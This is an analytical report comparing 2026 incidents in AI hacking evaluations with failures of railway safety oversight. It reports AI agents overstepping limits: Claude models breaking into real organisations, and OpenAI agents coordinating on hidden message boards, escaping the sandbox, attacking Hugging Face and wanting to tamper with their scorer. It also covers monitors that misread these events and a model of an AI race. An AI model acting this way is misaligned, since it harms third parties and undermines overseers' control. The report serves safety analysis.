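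Irregular, a security company, builds and runs such tests for several of the largest developers. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither knew about the faulty configuration until late July.

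It is less clear what Irregular believed. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, describes the internet access as unintentional. It also argues that a realistic test sometimes requires controlled access, because real attackers use the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The article describes the tests as typically having internet access. If that is right, Anthropic thought it was buying a test without internet access, while Irregular was used to supplying tests with it. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but Irregular's own list of lessons includes a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

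The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not discover it until July. It started looking only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

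The first search had also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR to examine. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another test by the same supplier. The fault had therefore existed for about six months before anyone found it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

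Irregular says the delay occurred because the break-ins were rare and hard to spot. They happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. This reasonably explains why nobody noticed the attacks, but it does much less to excuse the open connection, because an engineer can check whether a machine reaches the internet without reading any transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner.

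Unlike the quality manager at Railtrack, Anthropic had the knowledge of an informed client. It employs security specialists who could have checked the connection in each test environment, but it did not apply enough of that knowledge to what its supplier had built. Time may have been part of the reason, since Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

Anthropic also had trouble judging what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. It revised this view in September after a closer study, and now thinks that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real. It admits that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. One set of automated monitors made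 a similar mistake when Anthropic tried it on the records, classifying the most worrying case as a simulation because of the model's reasoning.

The change of explanation affects who has to fix what. Irregular can seal its test environments, but only Anthropic can train a less reckless model. Anthropic has also set requirements for outside firms that test its models without the usual safeguards.

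### What Irregular's account leaves open

Irregular concentrates on one scenario, in which its engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real web domain. Its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one, a lapse Irregular calls "human oversight". When a model could not find the simulated company, or mistook the real company for it, the open connection let the model attack the real company.

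Irregular also maintains that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which began in a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. A coincidence of names can explain only one of the three. The open connection is a more likely common cause, and Irregular explains it less than any other part of what happened.

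Outside experts made similar complaints in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular's explanations for the name implied different faults. If its staff checked the name poorly, they need a better check, but if the real domain appeared only after they had designed the test, they need to repeat the check before each run. Irregular did not make clear which had happened, and it gave no total for the incidents. A client deciding whether to hire Irregular again would want to know both.

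### One supplier and four developers

Irregular was also involved in the incidents at Meta and Google. A company spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving Meta's Muse Spark model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Fortune (2026) also obtained Meta's confirmation. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026, and Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the security issues were the same as in the other developers' cases.

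OpenAI was a fourth customer with the same problem. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved. This problem was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which did not depend on a connection left open by mistake.

Railtrack was a single client with about 2,000 contractors, whereas here at least four competing clients depended on one contractor, Irregular. Using a shared specialist has advantages, since Irregular can learn from every customer's tests and correct a fault for all of them at once. But a mistake in a shared test can affect every customer, and each developer normally sees only the records of its own models. Only Irregular was in a position to see the pattern, and it didn't notice it until a customer began looking.

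Google learned of its three incidents only in late July, when Irregular notified the developers concerned. It decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. The fault had been fixed by then, so the delay probably put nobody at further risk from it, but anyone assessing Irregular's record in August had an incomplete list of incidents.

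### When a developer breaks up its safety team

A developer can judge an outside evaluator's work only if some of its own staff understand the risks. Many developers have kept such staff in a central safety team. Some later dissolved that team and moved its members to other groups, often ones closer to the products.

The best-known early case is OpenAI's superalignment team, formed in 2023 to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it in 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Later that year OpenAI closed a team that advised on its readiness for more powerful AI.

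In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was moving its model behaviour team into a larger group that handles the later stages of model training. The team had about 14 researchers, who worked on problems such as the models' tendency to flatter users. The company argued that this work should be closer to the core development of its models. The team was not OpenAI's main safety group, but this is a typical argument for spreading specialists across an organisation.

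In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company, and a spokesperson said the staff would do similar work elsewhere, according to Data Phoenix. This is a weak example of lost safety expertise, since the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, not mainly to test models.

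The changes in July were more important. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, reportedly as part of "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). This would be the clearest example of a developer giving up the specialists it would need as an informed client, but OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

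There is a good argument for moving safety specialists into other groups. A specialist who works with a product team can object to a design while it is still easy to change. A central team may not hear about the design until a week before launch, when everyone else regards its objections as a nuisance. Product staff may also learn more about safety from a colleague than from a separate department.

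The company may keep its specialists but lose what they could do together. A team that tests every model can notice that two products share a weakness, while a specialist in one product group may never see the other product. A central team can also spend a year on a problem that has not yet appeared in any product. British Rail's researchers studied rail fatigue long before it caused the Hatfield crash, but a manager with a launch in six weeks would find such work hard to justify. Replacing specialists also becomes harder, because a product manager may not know enough about safety to judge whether a confident candidate is competent.

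This loss is easier to reverse than Railtrack's, because an AI developer's chief executive can bring its specialists back together in an afternoon if they haven't resigned, whereas Railtrack's former experts worked for other companies. There is also little direct evidence that these reorganisations have made models less safe. The reorganisations can't explain the failures with Irregular, which affected four developers and began months before OpenAI's changes in July.

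Whether anyone still has the knowledge and authority to reject a bad evaluation is a better test of a reorganisation than the team's name. Naming a safety lead often helped in the experiment with teams of AI agents. OpenAI's new structure also puts one executive in charge, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that the new vice-president will run both the research and safety teams. That person can settle disputes between the teams quickly, but is also responsible for the research progress that a failed safety test would delay.

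## Warnings that reach nobody able to act

A company can employ people who understand a danger and still fail to prevent it, because those people may not be able to stop the work. Someone then has to tell the people who can, and they have to understand why the danger matters.

A warning can fail because nobody notices it, because someone notices it but doesn't pass it on, or because it reaches people who lack the authority to act or the context to see why they should. These failures need different remedies. An extra alarm may help if nobody has noticed the danger, but it won't help staff who already know about it and can't stop the work. A warning that seems unmistakable after a crash may also have arrived alongside dozens of others that came to nothing.

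### Signal SN109

Signal SN109 stood on a gantry nearly two miles west of Paddington station in London, beside the signals for neighbouring lines. In the Ladbroke Grove crash of October 1999, the Thames Trains driver passed it at red, and the train collided with a First Great Western express coming the other way. Railway staff call running a red signal a "signal passed at danger". Most such events are harmless, because the driver soon notices and stops within the safety margin beyond the signal. But drivers had already passed SN109 at danger eight times since August 1993, which put it among the 22 signals in the country with the worst records.

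The signal was hard to read. British Rail had redesigned the tracks and signals outside Paddington in the early 1990s so that trains could use the lines in either direction, and a driver leaving the station had to pick out the right signal from a row. A bridge and the overhead wiring equipment interrupted the view. The red light was in an unusual position, to one side of the others, and on the morning of the crash low sun shone on the signals from behind the train. Lord Cullen concluded in the first part of his report that the driver had probably believed he had a signal to proceed. The Automatic Warning System could not show him that the signal was red, because its horn makes the same sound for yellow and red signals.

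Railtrack knew that drivers kept passing signals at danger around Paddington, and it formed several groups to consider the problem. Cullen found that their work was disjointed and ineffective, and achieved little. A group could discuss signal SN109 without obliging anyone to change it, so this case comes closest to a warning that reaches people without the authority to act.

The railway also had signal sighting committees to examine whether drivers could see a signal properly, but Railtrack repeatedly failed to convene one for SN109. Cullen blamed "a combination of incompetent management and inadequate process". The process was inadequate because nobody more senior checked whether the managers responsible for convening the committees were doing so. Senior managers therefore did not notice the missing safeguard, even though people below them knew about the problem with the signal.

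Two formal inquiries had given Railtrack further chances to act, one after a collision at Royal Oak, just outside Paddington, in November 1995, and the other after a serious incident at SN109 itself in February 1998. Both made recommendations, and Cullen called Railtrack's response to them a "lamentable failure". He also found that the company had persistently failed to assess the risks of the signalling in the area. Railtrack had the warnings, owned the signals and employed engineers who could have explained the danger, but it didn't follow the recommendations up, so these cases don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failure.

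Alison Forster, the operations and safety director of First Great Western, wrote to Railtrack in August 1998 to ask urgently what it intended to do about the signal. She could report the danger, but a train operator had no authority to move or redesign Railtrack's signals. One of her company's express trains was in the collision just over a year later.

As with the formal inquiries, the warning about Paddington reached an organisation that could have acted on it. The railway inspectorate, then part of the HSE, knew about the problem and had legal powers over Railtrack. Cullen heard that it was short of staff, had not pursued the issue vigorously and had trusted the companies too much.

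On the morning of the crash, signallers at the control centre in Slough had the last chance to act. Their screens showed that the train had passed signal SN109, and they had the means and authority to turn other signals red or send drivers an emergency radio message. But after years of harmless incidents, they at first expected the driver to stop, as drivers usually did. Cullen described a slack and complacent regime whose staff were not alert to how badly such an event could end. The signallers also had only about half a minute, so a quicker reaction might not have prevented the crash.

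### What nobody told the driver

The Thames Trains driver, Michael Hodder, had qualified about two weeks earlier and had never worked on the railway before his training. By 1999 it was industry practice to tell new drivers which signals on their routes other drivers had passed at danger. Nobody told Hodder that SN109 was one of them. His instructor told the inquiry that his job had been to teach Hodder to drive that type of train, not the routes.

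The instructor's answer would have been reasonable if someone else had been teaching the routes thoroughly. But an audit of the company's training found that instructors were not following the syllabus, which they considered unfit for purpose. They were using some of the weeks meant for learning routes for extra practice in handling the train. Instructors on each part of the course could therefore leave SN109 to those teaching another part.

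Cullen found that driver training had lost its "corporate memory". A new driver at a long-established depot might learn from colleagues which signals catch people out, even if the syllabus doesn't mention them. When the instructors are new and the course changes from one group of trainees to the next, somebody has to write this knowledge down and make sure each trainee gets it.

This is the clearest case at Ladbroke Grove of a warning that people noticed but failed to pass on. It doesn't fully explain the crash, because eight other drivers had passed the same signal at red. A better-trained driver would have been less likely to make the mistake, but later drivers would still have faced the same signal.

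Privatisation also doesn't explain everything about SN109. British Rail designed the layout, and drivers began passing the signal at danger before Railtrack existed. Railtrack's groups, committees and managers then failed to act on a signal that Railtrack itself owned. The clearest effects of dividing the railway into companies were that First Great Western could complain about the signal but not change it, and that information about the signal's history had to get from Railtrack into another company's training course.

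### Why the railway learned so little from its accidents

In the second part of his report, Cullen examined how the whole industry learned from accidents. He heard that investigations tended to concentrate on local faults and that many recommendations were not properly followed up. The evidence suggested that fragmentation and a culture of blame were reasons for this.

This could happen after a driver passes a red signal. The immediate cause is the driver's mistake, and the operator can respond by retraining or disciplining him. To find out why drivers keep making the same mistake in the same place, an investigator has to examine the signal, which belongs to another company. That company may expect to pay compensation if it admits a fault. The driver may also say less about what confused him if he expects to lose his job.

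Recommendations are similarly hard to follow up. The operator's investigators could recommend a change to the signal, but they could not give Railtrack a deadline or inspect its progress. The industry later got an independent investigator, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which Turner dates to 2005.

Cullen's evidence on this point came largely from people describing their industry's culture, so it can't show how much less the railway learned after privatisation than before. Blame is also common within single companies, where a manager may find it convenient to end an investigation at the driver. But SN109 supports the complaint about follow-up unusually well, because Railtrack had carried out the recommendations of two inquiries badly.

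### OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how warnings moved through a single AI developer. OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents in an environment meant to separate them from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

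The agents had found they could leave each other notes in an internal service that supplied them with software. These notes grew into a shared message board, which became central to the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving and finding notes | OpenAI reconstructed this activity later |
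| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the software service fail | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
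| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained wide access to OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert started an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face the next day |

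The team that saw the message board in May had noticed the warning, but OpenAI does not say in its account of that month whom the team told. The team may have told nobody, or it may have told people who did not see why the message board mattered. Agents were still using a message board a month later.

The alert on 27 June was a better opportunity, because responders investigated it and found that agents were communicating. The advice to let the run continue is somewhat understandable. As with Irregular's tests, staff would expect some suspicious activity from agents told to hack into something. It is hard to judge how careless the advice was without knowing how many similar alerts they handled that month.

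The responders lacked the context to interpret the alert if nobody had told them what the agents did in May. Those agents were doing ordinary tasks, not a hacking test. One was trying to complete a spreadsheet, and another needed a file from a protein database, but agents were still leaving each other notes and getting onto the internet. Knowing this would have made it harder for the responders to dismiss the June activity as a side effect of the test, and they might have judged the alert differently.

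By 5 July the problem was obvious enough that responders acted the same day. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed or understand the significance of agents communicating with each other. The warning does not seem to have got from the people who investigated the June alert to the people in charge of the July response.

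The leaders' ignorance affected what OpenAI repaired. It removed a shared credential, blocked the weaknesses it had found and limited what agents could ask the software service to do. It then moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages. These were sensible repairs for a break-in, but they did not change the agents' tendency to look for one another, which came partly from training. OpenAI says the agents that created the new message board on 8 July came from a model trained while the earlier board was available. It later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run.

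This resembles Cullen's complaint about investigations that concentrate on local faults. OpenAI fixed the damaged service and then resumed running agents with the same tendencies in it. A full response to the May observation might have led OpenAI to change the training as well, although it is impossible to know whether anyone would have understood the cause so early.

### An outside account of the same weeks

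Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

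The new board grew quickly. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart, and some were already communicating on a smaller board by the afternoon of 8 July. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If responders had warned colleagues to look for a second message board when the evaluations restarted, those colleagues would have had plenty of activity to find.

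The agents made little attempt to hide what they were doing from people. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wanted to tamper with their own records, but the reasoning they saw about this was aimed at the test's automatic scorer, not at human staff. The warning signs between 8 and 19 July were therefore in plain language in OpenAI's records, but nobody noticed them in time.

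Those records are hard to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and a person who opened one transcript at random might have seen nothing unusual. The investigators had to give most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch.

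Still, OpenAI already offered its customers a tool that could have helped, though its own researchers did not have that protection here. The tool is an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI had good reason to switch off safeguards that stop a model from hacking, since it wanted to measure how well the model could hack. But a reviewer that only reported to staff would not have interfered with the measurement.

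Almost everything known about who knew what at OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the observations in May and the detection on 19 July. Its agreed scope also excluded assessing OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's handling of its own investigation. Its account matches OpenAI's on the failure of the service, the security investigation on 5 July and the approval to restart on 7 July, but it relies partly on OpenAI's statements for these. The investigators also saw a transcript from about 26 June in which an agent discovers a message board, which is some independent evidence of the earlier one.

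Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. They said this in late July and August, after OpenAI had gone back through its records, so their accounts don't show what anyone at the company knew before the attack.

OpenAI has an interest in how it tells the story, but its statements about the advice on 27 June and its leaders' ignorance on 5 July embarrass the company, so they are more believable than a claim that its staff had done everything right. The reasons for the decisions are less certain than the dates.

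### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of circumstances. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible, the research model had learned to be extremely persistent, and messages from other agents drew it away from its assigned task. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests made up 22% of the evaluation's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

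Those figures support the explanation well. Agents with solvable tasks had much less need to look for help, and agents that gave up sooner would have had less time to find the board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack together, so its staff had no earlier example to compare with what they saw in May and June.

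The explanation accounts for the agents' behaviour better than for the company's slow response. Parts of the combination had already appeared, though the full combination may have been rare. The agents that left the first notes in May were also stuck on tasks they could not complete, and the responders in June had seen agents communicating during ExploitGym itself. OpenAI partly accepts this, saying that with hindsight some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has since promised to centralise how it handles incidents.

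### Teams inside a company and companies in a chain

OpenAI's warnings failed to pass between groups within the same company. No contract prevented the team that saw the message board in May from telling the responders in June, and neither group would have owed the other compensation. The incident is therefore fairly good evidence that boundaries between teams can block information much as boundaries between companies do. SN109 also supports this, because most of the people who failed to deal with it worked for Railtrack.

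Both cases show that splitting a large organisation into teams can be enough to make people lose warnings, which weakens the claim that the cause is splitting an industry into companies. Company boundaries may still make a difference, since neither case includes a comparison with a similar organisation divided in another way.

A single company should find it easier to act once the right people understand the danger, because it doesn't need another company's permission. This authority helped OpenAI only after its leaders had a reason to use it. The company began stopping its ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the alert on 19 July, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. Railtrack had the same authority to change signal SN109 but left it in use for years.

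Another delay arose because OpenAI and Hugging Face were separate companies. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without publicly naming who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer that might have lost data. The two companies did not compare their findings until 20 July. Some of the stolen credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

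By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, so a faster exchange could not have prevented it. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its servers, but only OpenAI could switch them off. Agents were still running on 19 July and got deep into OpenAI's own systems, and a faster exchange might have prevented some of that.

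## Pressure for speed

OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July 2026, two days after responders discovered that someone had taken control of the software service its agents were using. Staff may have been in too much of a hurry to ask why this had happened, or they may simply have repaired the service quickly, and the dates alone don't show which. Most claims that an organisation put speed ahead of safety have the same problem, because outsiders can see a tight schedule more easily than what people gave up to meet it.

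### Speed, cost and efficiency

Speed pressure can come from a fine, a lost bonus or a rival's head start, and also from a boss who dislikes bad news.

Cost cutting often accompanies pressure for speed, but the two can conflict. Halving the number of inspectors saves money but will probably make inspections take longer, and a manager in a hurry may spend more, for example on overtime. The combination is most dangerous when an organisation loses staff and keeps the old deadline.

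Efficiency means doing the same job with less time or money, as when a developer replaces a week of manual testing with an automated test that finds the same faults in an hour. One way to tell efficiency from haste is to ask whether someone who found a serious fault on the afternoon before the deadline could still get a postponement. If so, the organisation has less time but as much oversight as before. Oversight falls when people skip the check, or run it but can't or won't act on the result.

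### The Clapham Junction crash

Pressure for speed can arise without private companies or competitors. In 1988 the state-owned British Rail was replacing the 1936 signalling on the lines into London's Waterloo station. At about 8.10 am on 12 December, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction and then hit a third train coming the other way. The crash killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. The signal behind the stationary train should have been red but was not.

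The barrister Anthony Hidden (1989), in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*, traced the signal failure to one old wire. On Sunday 27 November, a senior technician, Hemingway, was rewiring a room full of relays, the electrical switches that controlled the signals. He disconnected the old wire at only one end and pushed that end aside without cutting it back, tying it away or insulating it. Two weeks later he disturbed the wire while replacing the relay next to it, and its bare end touched its old terminal. Current could then reach the signal even when a train was on the track ahead, so the signal did not turn red.

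Hemingway had been working seven days a week. In the 13 weeks before the crash, 28% of the workforce worked every day and another 34% had only one day off each fortnight. Weekend shifts were popular because constant overtime could double a technician's basic pay, from £8,000 to £16,000 a year in Hemingway's case. Staff volunteered by ticking a sheet on the depot notice board, and nobody matched the volunteers to the work.

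Hidden judged that someone had probably interrupted Hemingway, who then forgot that he had not finished, and that months without proper days off had probably dulled his concentration. Hemingway blamed neither tiredness nor pressure. Hidden rejected the suggestion that the workforce was exhausted, because the weekday workload was light and weekend shifts included hours of waiting.

The staff were working every weekend because the timetable for the work had no spare weekends between July 1988 and August 1989. Gordon Callander, a fairly junior manager, had drawn it up in 1986 on his own initiative because nobody else was planning the work in detail. He asked for three extra months before one of the later stages and three more before the next, but never got them. Skilled staff then left, some because they disliked working weekends, and no senior manager revised the programme to suit the smaller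 workforce.

One of British Rail's managing directors told the inquiry that the railway would postpone work if it didn't have enough staff. People lower down did not know this and thought the dates were "set in stone", and no manager wanted to be the first to say that the targets were out of reach. That reluctance was enough to create pressure for speed, even though British Rail would not have had to pay another company for finishing late and no rival was trying to resignal Waterloo first.

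### The check that nobody made

British Rail's written instruction, issued in May 1987, required an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer compares the number of wires on each terminal with the number on the diagram. This would have revealed Hemingway's mistake, because the terminal where he had left the old wire attached had two wires instead of one.

The supervisor spent that Sunday outside, doing manual work with a gang on the track, and never entered the relay room. The engineer in charge of testing was filling the post temporarily and didn't think wire counts were his responsibility. Callander, who had run the project's testing before him, had never read the instruction properly and said he had been too busy. The man who had been in charge of testing for the whole region admitted to a "blind spot" about wire counts.

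British Rail had also had a warning in November 1985, when a signal near Oxted in Surrey wrongly showed green, partly because someone had connected two wires where there should have been one. The internal report called for wire counts. Managers took 18 months to issue the new instruction and ran no training course on testing before the crash.

Lack of time on the day doesn't explain the missing count. Hemingway had finished by early afternoon and then waited for the testing to begin, and the testing engineer had been in the building since half past nine. The timetable did harm earlier, because it kept the same people at work every weekend and left supervisors to fill in for missing technicians. Some faults had nothing to do with the timetable. Hemingway had failed to cut back old wires throughout his 16 years on the railway, and nobody had ever corrected him. Hidden found no deliberate decision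 to cut corners on safety.

Clapham is therefore a case of lost oversight, with speed pressure as one of several causes. It is less clear evidence about undivided organisations because British Rail, though a single organisation, was divided internally. Different managers controlled the project's finances, design, installation and outside contractors, and no one below the regional engineer was in charge of them all. These divisions made it easier for everyone to assume that someone else had checked the timetable.

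The project's history also shows that delay can be dangerous. British Rail first proposed the new signalling in 1978 but did not get final approval until December 1984. Over two of those years, failures of the old equipment rose by 26%, and three of the failures were of a dangerous kind that can stop a signal from showing red. Setting no deadline would have left passengers depending on brittle wiring for longer.

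### Delay payments on the privatised railway

After privatisation, contracts required Railtrack and the train operators to pay for the delays they caused. When a signal or other Railtrack equipment failed and made trains late, Railtrack compensated their operators. If a train broke down and held up others, its operator paid Railtrack, which compensated the other operators. The contracts allowed for a normal amount of lateness, and a company that did better than this could earn money. Staff on both sides spent much of their time arguing over which company had caused each delay.

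Without the payments, Railtrack would have had little financial reason to care about punctuality, because operators could not take their trains to another company's track. But the payments also made caution expensive. If a manager slowed trains over a doubtful rail, Railtrack had to pay for the delays straight away, while the derailment this was meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

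In the second part of his report on Ladbroke Grove, Lord Cullen considered whether the pressure for speed had affected safety. He thought the gap between the penalties for lateness and the fines for safety breaches gave the impression that punctuality mattered more. In 1999, for example, the Rail Regulator threatened Railtrack with a penalty of millions of pounds for each percentage point by which it missed a target for reducing delays. A court fined Great Western £1.5 million after the Southall crash.

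The comparison leaves out most of what a crash costs a company. The Hatfield crash cost Railtrack hundreds of millions of pounds and helped cause its collapse, so a board that thought carefully about money had good reason to fear an accident. The people deciding whether to slow a train may have judged the risk differently, because they heard about delays constantly and most of them would never be responsible for a fatal crash.

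Cullen heard conflicting evidence about whether pressure for performance was at odds with safety. Consultants spoke of the "noise" surrounding performance, a good description of a workplace where nobody orders unsafe work but everyone keeps asking about late trains. Railtrack's chief executive admitted that there was a tension between performance and safety. The Rail Regulator disagreed, and there is a good case for that view, because cracked rails and failing signals cause delays as well as danger, so a company that maintains its equipment properly should do better on both counts. The argument is weaker when the company must choose between running trains over a suspect rail today and closing the line to inspect it.

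Cullen said he had no specific evidence that anyone had put performance first in practice. The HSE later funded a study of how railway staff interpreted rewards and sanctions, *Organisational dynamics and safety culture in UK train operating companies*. Researchers spoke to more than 500 staff at four operators in 2003 and 2004. The HSE described the findings as complex.

Speed pressure would explain why, before the Hatfield crash, Railtrack let trains run at 115 mph over a rail it knew was cracked, but so would managers' failure to understand how quickly such a rail can fail. The delay payments may have made Railtrack slower to act before the crash, but they did not stop it from slowing trains across the country afterwards. They are good evidence that Railtrack had an incentive to avoid slowing trains, but only weak evidence that safety oversight suffered as a result.

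### A model of an AI race

Competition can put organisations that delay at a disadvantage, even without formal penalties. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. The team chooses how many safety precautions to take, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a weak team can catch up by taking risks. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

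The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

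When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), provided this is below 1. With two teams, and *e* and μ both equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50% whichever team wins.

Neither team has a reason to change its safety level, because the gain and loss from a small change cancel out. If one team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005.

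Suppose the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is for each to choose a safety level of half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and wins by 0.4 to 0.3, with a 60% chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one could abandon its precautions and score 0.6. The stronger team must then lower its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, to avoid falling behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

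Those two figures are for one pair of capabilities. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
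| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the race is more dangerous with more rivals and safer with less enmity. The model's most surprising result is that information also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. When enmity is low, however, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

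Adding rivals can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Nobody knows the real values of μ or *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model explains how sensible teams could reach a level of risk that none would choose if they could decide together. But it assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that only the winner matters and that nobody outside the race can step in.

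### When safety pays

Real companies can also gain from being careful. A bank will probably pay more for a customer-service assistant that doesn't leak account details. Courts can make companies pay for harm, and a developer known for accidents may struggle to recruit. In the model's terms, some precautions would then raise a team's score instead of reducing it.

Commercial airlines compete fiercely and fly very safely, partly because passengers avoid a company whose planes crash, so competition does not always make products less safe. Competition protects safety best when buyers can judge safety for themselves, or when whoever suffers the harm can sue or take their business elsewhere. The organisations that Claude broke into from Irregular's tests had not bought those tests and could not have chosen a more careful supplier.

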